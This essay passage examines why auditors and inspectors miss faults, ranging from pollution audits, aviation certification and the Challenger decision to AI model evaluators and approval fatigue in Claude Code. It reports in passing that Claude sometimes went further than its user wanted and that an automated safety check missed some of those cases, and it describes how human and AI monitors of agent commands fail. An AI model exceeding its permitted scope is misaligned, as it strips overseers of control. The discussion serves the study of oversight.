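The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Duflo and colleagues think it improved reporting further, but the evidence for this is weaker because they did not assign the bonus at random.

A regulator therefore can't adopt central payment alone and cite Gujarat as proof that it works. Rotation alone looks even less promising, since the old system already limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors. Pollution is unusually easy to back-check because a second person can repeat the measurement in the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later. It is much harder to repeat a judgment about whether a company's safety practices are good enough.

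### When only insiders understand the product

An auditor with nothing to gain can still fail if she doesn't understand what she is auditing. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, even though their employer gains from a quick approval. The FAA accepts this apparent conflict of interest because those employees know the aircraft far better than its own staff could, and because it would need many more engineers to do all the work itself.

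Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA office responsible had fewer than 50 people to oversee about 1,500 in Boeing's approval organisation.

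In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional investigation later cited, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Letting Boeing employees act for the FAA gave much of the decision to people whose employer wanted an approval, while people without that interest lacked the information to challenge it.

Ending delegation would not have solved this by itself. The FAA had no stake in Gulfstream sales but still approved the faulty throttle restriction based on drawings. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act for it and set penalties for pressuring those people. A protocol could also require insiders to report any change to a safety-critical figure, such as those 2.5 degrees, and have someone outside the company decide whether to reopen the review.

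### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Third-party evaluators of AI models face both difficulties. They need developers to show them how the models work, and until recently they usually negotiated terms with each developer separately. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

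An evaluator in that position finds it hard to insist on better terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the article, thinks developers have all the bargaining power.

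Refusing payment removes only some conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and for free computing. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with these companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove some conflicts, but it might leave evaluators in the FAA's position with MCAS.

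### The September pledges and what followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the matter is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

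On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. They wanted evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in business, which seems inconsistent with the condition on other business. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. Accenture may well do the evaluations properly, but it could lose both contracts if Anthropic dislikes the results.

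METR, which uses its own funding, reached a different arrangement with Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

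Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but unlike those inspectors, whom a bank can't send away, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

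METR had already been working on a separate assessment, under stricter publication terms, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its report, METR says that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR published this in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have published that finding.

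Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, and one of its founders acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR was at least able to disclose that redactions were made, so readers know how much is missing.

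### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

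OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a reviewer it expects to be difficult. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it, although the committee is not entirely outside the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

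Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

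Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. It will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but the public can't rely on Goodfire as it would on an auditor.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the terms fall well short of Altman's September promise, mainly because they limit what the assessors can see and whom they can talk to. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on too much of the investigation. Mowshowitz is also disappointed about access, but he considers the four groups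 credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

Working inside a company puts its own pressure on an evaluator. Bazerman and his colleagues argued that auditors are less willing to harm people they know, and an evaluator who works alongside a research team for four months will know its members quite well. Some evaluators may also hope for a job at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period normally delays an auditor from joining the client, and it is useful only if it is long enough to make the job less tempting.

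### Other ways to pay

The people who rely on an audit could pay for it themselves. Hospitals could jointly hire a laboratory to test infusion pumps. But a hospital that didn't contribute would still benefit from the results, so many would wait for others to pay. This problem is worse for AI audits because the people at risk include almost everyone.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. The plan would also rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

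Anthropic's planned investment in the Accenture partnership averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's covers building capacity as well as carrying out evaluations. Still, the size of the investment suggests that developers can afford a pooled fund, and that giving up the choice of evaluator is the harder step.

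Insurers are another possibility. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to found an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. An insurer that must pay for an accident has a direct reason to want an honest inspection, and can offer lower premiums to companies that pass. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that this is harder for AI, where losses could be enormous and widespread, and that it would need clear liability laws. If courts don't make a developer pay for the harm it causes, its insurer has little reason to prevent that harm.

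| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Work can start quickly | An unwelcome finding may cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Donors | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | The evaluator has no fee to lose | The developer can still withdraw access |
| A voluntary pooled fund | The fund | No single client controls the evaluator's income | Developers can leave or lobby for lenient evaluators |
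| A compulsory levy | A regulator or a body it appoints | Developers can't leave | The regulator may lack expertise or come under political pressure |
| An insurer | The insurer | The payer loses money if the evaluator misses a fault | The insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover |

Changing who pays would replicate only part of what the researchers did in Gujarat. A fund or regulator would also have to assign the evaluators, pay enough for thorough work and arrange back-checks. In AI, a second team could do a back-check by repeating a random fifth of the first team's tests, with the same access and no knowledge of the first team's results. The researchers' September letter suggested giving several evaluation groups the same level of access, which would make this possible. OpenAI has instead given its four assessors largely different tasks, so if one makes a mistake, the others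 may have no chance to notice it.

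## Keeping inspectors alert

A reviewer with nothing to gain from the result can still miss a fault because she has stopped looking carefully. The pump firm's technician skimmed most of the log after eleven hours on shift. A well-rested colleague might have skimmed it too if the last hundred logs had contained nothing of interest, or if she believed the chief engineer had already read this one.

### Half an hour at the clock

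During the Second World War, the British air force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators. He found that they lost 10 to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes, and the air force made their shifts much shorter.

Mackworth imitated the job with a large dial whose pointer jumped forward about once a second. At rare, irregular intervals it made a double jump, and the person watching had to press a button. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and people became noticeably worse at spotting the double jumps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Limits on working hours don't prevent it, because it begins long before anyone would call the watcher overworked. A technician who watches 60 pumps for a warning light will probably do worse in her second hour than in her first, even if she starts well rested.

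Most auditors read logs and documents that stay in front of them, so their work is closer to medical screening than to vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments vanish, whereas a scan remains on the screen until the expert moves on. She can look again if she is unsure, but she also decides when to stop, and that decision depends partly on what she expects to find.

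### Why people miss rare faults

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect is easy to overlook because the total number of misses goes down. In 1,000 bags, people would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) but 3 of 10 (30%). Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an inspector because a screener who passed every bag without looking would be right 99% of the time when only 10 bags contained targets.

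*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people answer "nothing there" sooner and look directly at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. They find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the effect is that they require more evidence before they say yes.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners. The targets these professionals look for at work are much rarer than one in a hundred. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. When a firm improves its pumps, the remaining faults become rarer and probably harder for a safety auditor to catch.

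### When somebody has already checked

People also look less carefully when they think the work is already done. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine automation bias, but a trusted colleague can have the same effect. Some reliance is reasonable, since a test rig that has been right 500 times is probably right again. It becomes dangerous when the organisation counts a less careful second check as a full one.

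Suppose a machine misses 10% of faults and a person working carefully misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of faults should get past both. But if the person properly examines only one case in four because the machine has already passed them, she catches only a fifth of the faults it missed. Then 8% of all faults get through, even though the organisation still pays for two checks and its records show two signatures.

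A person who only monitors a machine may also lose the skill to take over when it fails, because she gets fewer chances to learn how the system works.

### Restaurant inspections late in the day

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, looked for these lapses in 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. The inspectors worked alone and often visited several kitchens in a day.

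Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, which amounts to about 9% fewer in the fourth than in the first (1 − 0.9685³ ≈ 0.09). Ibanez and Toffel, in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, report an average of 2.42 violations per inspection, so inspectors would overlook roughly one extra violation for every four or five kitchens they visit fourth in the day.

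Ibanez and Toffel tested whether inspectors were leaving the cleaner kitchens until later in the day and found that this didn't explain the decline. The inspectors also had little freedom to do so, because due dates and travel distances largely fixed their schedules. They need evidence to cite a violation, so they were presumably missing real violations late in the day rather than inventing them in the morning.

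Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, based on the length of that kitchen's previous inspection. This looks more like convenience than fatigue, because an inspector who wants to go home may be alert, and a break won't make her more thorough.

An inspector also cited 1.51% more violations at a kitchen for each violation she had found at the previous one. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen affects an inspector's mood and leads her to expect more violations. The published version of their study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures fatigue by time spent inspecting instead of the number of visits, and again finds a decline in violations cited. It estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effects of earlier findings doubled.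 A manager could hardly achieve all of that, so 11% is better read as an upper limit.

Hospital staff show a similar decline. Ibanez and Toffel cite a 2015 study by Dai and colleagues, which found that health workers followed hand-washing rules less often as their shifts went on. Washing hands is a secondary task that other people rarely see, so tired staff may neglect it to concentrate on their patients. The decline among inspectors is more surprising, because citing violations is their main job and anyone can read the result.

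The pace of work matters too. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* covers 42,349 occasions on which hospital staff should have cleaned their hands. Compliance stayed stable until staff faced about 30 such occasions an hour, then fell significantly.

### The parole judges

In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published a study of eight judges who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. As Ibanez and Toffel summarise it, the judges became more likely to refuse as they made more decisions during the day, and a food break reduced this tendency. The proposed explanation was that repeated decisions wear people out, and tired judges prefer to leave things as they are.

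Critics object that the cases may not have come up in random order. If prisoners without lawyers are less likely to get parole and their cases usually come last before a break, refusals would rise towards the break and drop after it, even if the judges never tired. Time management could have a similar effect. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases of the session will mostly be refusals.

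Neither objection proves that the judges were alert all day. But we can't tell from the study how much of the pattern came from fatigue, so it would be unwise to base a break schedule on its numbers. The restaurant study is more convincing because it covers far more decision-makers and includes a direct test of whether the order of visits explained its result.

The two studies also seem to conflict, since tired judges became harsher and tired inspectors became more lenient. Both results make sense if tired people choose whatever takes less effort, because an inspector has to document a violation and may have to argue about it with the owner. But this explanation could be made to fit either result after the fact. Anyone who uses it to design an audit should decide beforehand which verdict takes less effort, then check whether that verdict becomes more common late in the day.

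### Which remedies work

Mackworth's results support shorter sessions fairly directly, at least for continuous watching. For inspections, Ibanez and Toffel suggest limiting how many each person does in a day or spreading them more evenly. The inspectors they spoke to thought this could often be done without extra cost. Only about 9% of the inspections in their data were an inspector's fourth or later of the day, so a daily cap of three would mean moving fairly few visits.

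Rotating people between tasks should reduce monotony, but switching takes time, and Ibanez and Toffel cite research in which people performed better when they did similar tasks in a row. It probably makes sense to rotate people who watch a screen but let someone halfway through a complicated log finish it.

Putting cases in random order stops one supplier from always getting the last appointment of the day, though it does not make inspectors less tired. It also lets the organisation measure the effect of fatigue, because if inspectors find fewer faults late in the day, easier cases are no longer a likely explanation. Critics of the parole study could not have raised their objection if a computer had shuffled the cases.

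The low-prevalence effect is harder to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. Planting known faults in real work is an attempt to get the same benefit. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, which suggests that a minimum reading time for each page of a log would do little.

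The two searchers in that experiment worked together, which may be why the second added so little. A second look should be more useful if it is done separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images into the workload did not detect more cancers than double screening.

Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it, although there is little good evidence that this prevents errors. Like any second reviewer, she is probably more useful if she works out the dose from the prescription before seeing her colleague's answer. This takes longer, so a ward might reserve it for the medicines where an error would do the most harm.

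Automating the dull part of a check can help or hurt, depending on which cases reach the person. Suppose a machine examines 1,000 items, ten of them dangerous. It catches nine and wrongly flags four safe ones. If the machine blocks everything it flags and a person reads the rest, she has 987 items, only one of them dangerous, and the low-prevalence effect will be severe. If she reads only the 13 flagged items, nine are dangerous and she has good reason to concentrate. But then nobody checks the tenth dangerous item, so someone should also examine a random sample of what the machine passed.

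### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software companies now face this choice every day. Developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the main code. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

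Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The number of developers also grew, so the total volume tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
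| Pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) | Low | Slightly lower |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge and revert rates as essentially flat and see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because if developers had been merging code that immediately broke the product, they would have had to revert much more of it.

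The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality, because a careless reviewer approves bad code as readily as good code. The company also began letting some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval, so a merge no longer always meant that a person had approved the code. The revert rate is a better measure, but it counts only faults that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change.

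The revert rate could miss a large decline in review quality. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault. Careful reviewers catch 30 and hurried ones catch 10, so the number that reach customers doubles from 20 to 40. If developers notice and revert one in ten of these during the study, reverts rise from two to four per 1,000, an increase of 0.2 percentage points that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The revert rate could also stay flat because the AI wrote better code while the reviewers got worse at checking it.

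He and his colleagues also looked for bug fixes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But they estimated with a model that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

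The reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and far more code to spread it over, so it would be unfair to conclude that they had become lazy. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. Within the same author's output for the same month, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments, so people weren't simply approving AI's work without scrutiny.

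Other studies found mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. But human comments per thousand lines of code fell. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

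But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people. These results are compatible, because a long pull request can attract more comments in total but fewer per line. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are keeping up should measure how much of the code someone has examined, and could have a second reviewer repeat a random sample of the reviews.

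### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents also run commands, some of which can delete files or send data outside the company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before most such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

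If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

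Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly see more requests. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. Users with real projects may be more careful, but they may also be more rushed.

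Anthropic's automatic check, which uses an AI model to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. A tired person reviewing every command after the check would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

The study supported a product change that Anthropic was making, so an outside replication would be valuable. Anthropic's earlier tests were also less favorable to automation. An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examined every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

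Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already told the program to stop asking about commands of this type or used a mode that skips the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. The case for the automatic check is much stronger for those users, because without it nobody would review the commands.

When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may only want a different design, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan. Still, people apparently read questions that are infrequent and whose answers affect the work. A company could let software handle routine commands and ask people about a few important decisions, such as whether an agent may access the live customer database.

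### Four days to test a model

Evaluators of unreleased AI models often have very little time to check a lot of material. SecureBio, for example, got four days with OpenAI's Astra instead of 20 or more. Suppose three evaluators have to read 1,200 records of a model's behaviour, and each record takes five minutes. Over 20 days, each person reads 20 records a day, which takes less than two hours. Over four days, each person reads 100 a day, which takes more than eight hours without a break.

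The shorter schedule leaves no time to read records twice or follow up anything odd. If evaluators respond as the food inspectors did, they will find less in the records they read later each day and hurry through any that could keep them late. The worst behaviour may also be rare, so they may read hundreds of uneventful records before they reach it. Extra staff would help, but if the developer has to approve each person, it may not do so in time.

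Evaluators can hand some of the reading to AI, as the outside researchers did during their six days at OpenAI. But they then have to check the AI's conclusions in the same few days, and they may trust it simply because they lack time. Access agreements could instead base the length of the review period on the amount of material and restart it if the developer supplies a new version of the model. If the release date can't move, the evaluators could read a random sample of the records carefully and publish how many they read and how many hours it took.

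## Getting an unwelcome finding to the person who decides

After an evaluator reads the right record and spots the fault, somebody with the power to stop the release still has to hear about it, take it seriously and act. At the pump firm, the log had recorded four silent alarms before anyone signed the form. Similarly, in many well-known disasters, somebody had found the fault, sometimes months earlier and in writing, and the organisation went ahead anyway.

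### The night before Challenger

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's two boosters. Hot gas had damaged the rings on several flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. On January 27, 1986, the day before Challenger's morning launch, forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap.

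That evening, Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The engineers presented their evidence, and Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the joints on the coldest flight so far, when hot gas had leaked badly past the rings.

NASA's managers attacked the recommendation, pointing out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked if he was supposed to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

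Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, again argued for waiting. Nobody produced new data. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to launch without asking the engineers to vote.

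When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching Challenger after all, a NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it instead. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard that Thiokol had first advised against it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

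Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Suppose everyone had agreed that a joint had a 30% chance of failing. Challenger would have stayed on the ground if NASA launched only when somebody showed that the risk was below 1%, but it would have flown if NASA delayed only when somebody showed that the risk was above 90%. With so little data, nobody could have shown either, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

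Better evidence was available. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings. There were seven, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

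(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The commission chose its cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data, so the pattern is probably a little weaker than it appears. But anyone who had to prove that the launch was safe would have needed to explain those four flights.

### Pressure or habit?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol had reason to worry about losing business, because NASA was considering a second booster supplier. On this reading, the managers knew enough to stop but gave in to commercial and schedule pressure.

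Diane Vaughan disagrees. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the source of the idea of normalisation of deviance, she argues that engineers and managers had together accepted the damage to the rings on flight after flight, following the official procedures each time. The 53°F limit therefore looked like a sudden break with Thiokol's earlier advice. At NASA, people were also expected to support their arguments with numbers, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the danger. Vaughan adds that a manager who was coldly weighing the consequences would have waited, since losing a shuttle would disrupt the schedule far more than a day's delay.

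Her account explains why nobody at NASA seems to have felt that they were gambling with seven lives. It explains less well why Lund changed his mind within half an hour, with no new data, after his boss told him to think like a manager. Both explanations are probably partly right, because people give in to pressure more easily when what they are accepting already seems normal.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem was pressure, NASA could have given the decision to somebody with no schedule to protect. If it was habit, an independent manager who had approved all the earlier flights might have approved this one too, so NASA also needed somebody to keep comparing the O-rings with their original specification.

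### Columbia, 17 years later

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. Several engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to learn how bad the damage was.

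The manager in charge of the mission's daily decisions asked whether anyone had a mandatory need for the pictures, and ended the effort to get them when nobody claimed one. But the engineers couldn't show that they needed the pictures without first seeing them. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it to his superiors. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

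The board concluded that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and have sole power to grant exceptions to the requirements. The group would get its funding from outside the shuttle programme and have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so a manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would have to persuade people with no stake in the launch date.

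NASA created such an authority and later gave its powers to chief engineers and safety officials outside the programmes' chain of command. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its safety chief voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they expected more foam to come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, since they accepted that the crew had a refuge.

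Discovery landed safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right, because a launch with a 1% risk of disaster also ends well 99 times in 100. The process was better than in 1986 because Griffin, who made the final decision, knew who objected and why. But he wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, so the person deciding still had a schedule to meet.

### A surgeon the institute wanted to believe

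The person who decides may also be protecting a reputation. In 2010 the Karolinska Institute, the Swedish medical university that awards the Nobel prize in medicine, recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini despite some very negative references. He became famous for replacing patients' windpipes with plastic ones seeded with their own stem cells. He performed the operation on three patients at the neighbouring university hospital, and all three later died.

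In 2014 four doctors at the hospital complained that Macchiarini's papers reported much better results than the medical records showed. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from another university, to investigate. In May 2015 he found scientific misconduct in seven papers. The institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, considered further replies from Macchiarini and his co-authors and rejected the finding in August. He said the work fell short of the institute's standards in some respects but was not misconduct.

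In January 2016 a Swedish television documentary showed what had happened to the patients, and *Vanity Fair* reported that Macchiarini had made false claims about his career. Hamsten resigned in February and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In June 2018, three years after Gerdin's report, the institute found Macchiarini and six co-authors guilty of misconduct in six papers. A Swedish appeals court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients.

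Gerdin was independent, competent and apparently right, but he could only advise. The decision was up to the institute, which had recruited Macchiarini and would share his disgrace. Since 2020, a national board has decided cases of serious research misconduct in Sweden. Universities still have to refer suspected cases to the board, so someone inside must be willing to complain.

The 2018 verdict may discourage people from reporting faulty work they helped to produce. One of the four doctors who had complained was among the six co-authors found guilty, and the institute criticised the other three, because all four had put their names to some of the papers. People who help to produce faulty work often know most about what is wrong with it. An organisation that wants to hear from them could promise to treat early disclosure as a strong reason for leniency.

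### Teaching juniors to challenge

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain was head of the airline's 747 training and had appeared in its advertisements. He started to take off without clearance while the Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer, who had followed the radio traffic, asked whether the Pan Am jet was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and nobody raised the matter again.

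The engineer had noticed the danger but expressed it as a question, which a confident captain could easily dismiss. After Tenerife and several other accidents, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and juniors to make them. One common method, PACE, gives the junior person four steps, each firmer than the last. The technician at the pump firm could use it like this.

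| Step | Purpose | What the technician might say |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Ask for the missing information | "Has anyone checked that the rig was at fault?" |
| Alert | Name the danger | "If it wasn't, some of these pumps will run out of power without warning a nurse." |
| Challenge | Object to the plan and offer another | "I don't think we should sign until we've run a known good pump on the rig." |
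| Emergency | Warn that the danger is immediate and act | "I'm not signing this, and I'm phoning the quality director now." |

These steps let her speak up without starting a row. A chief engineer who has had the same training will recognise the third step as part of the procedure and may be less inclined to take it personally.

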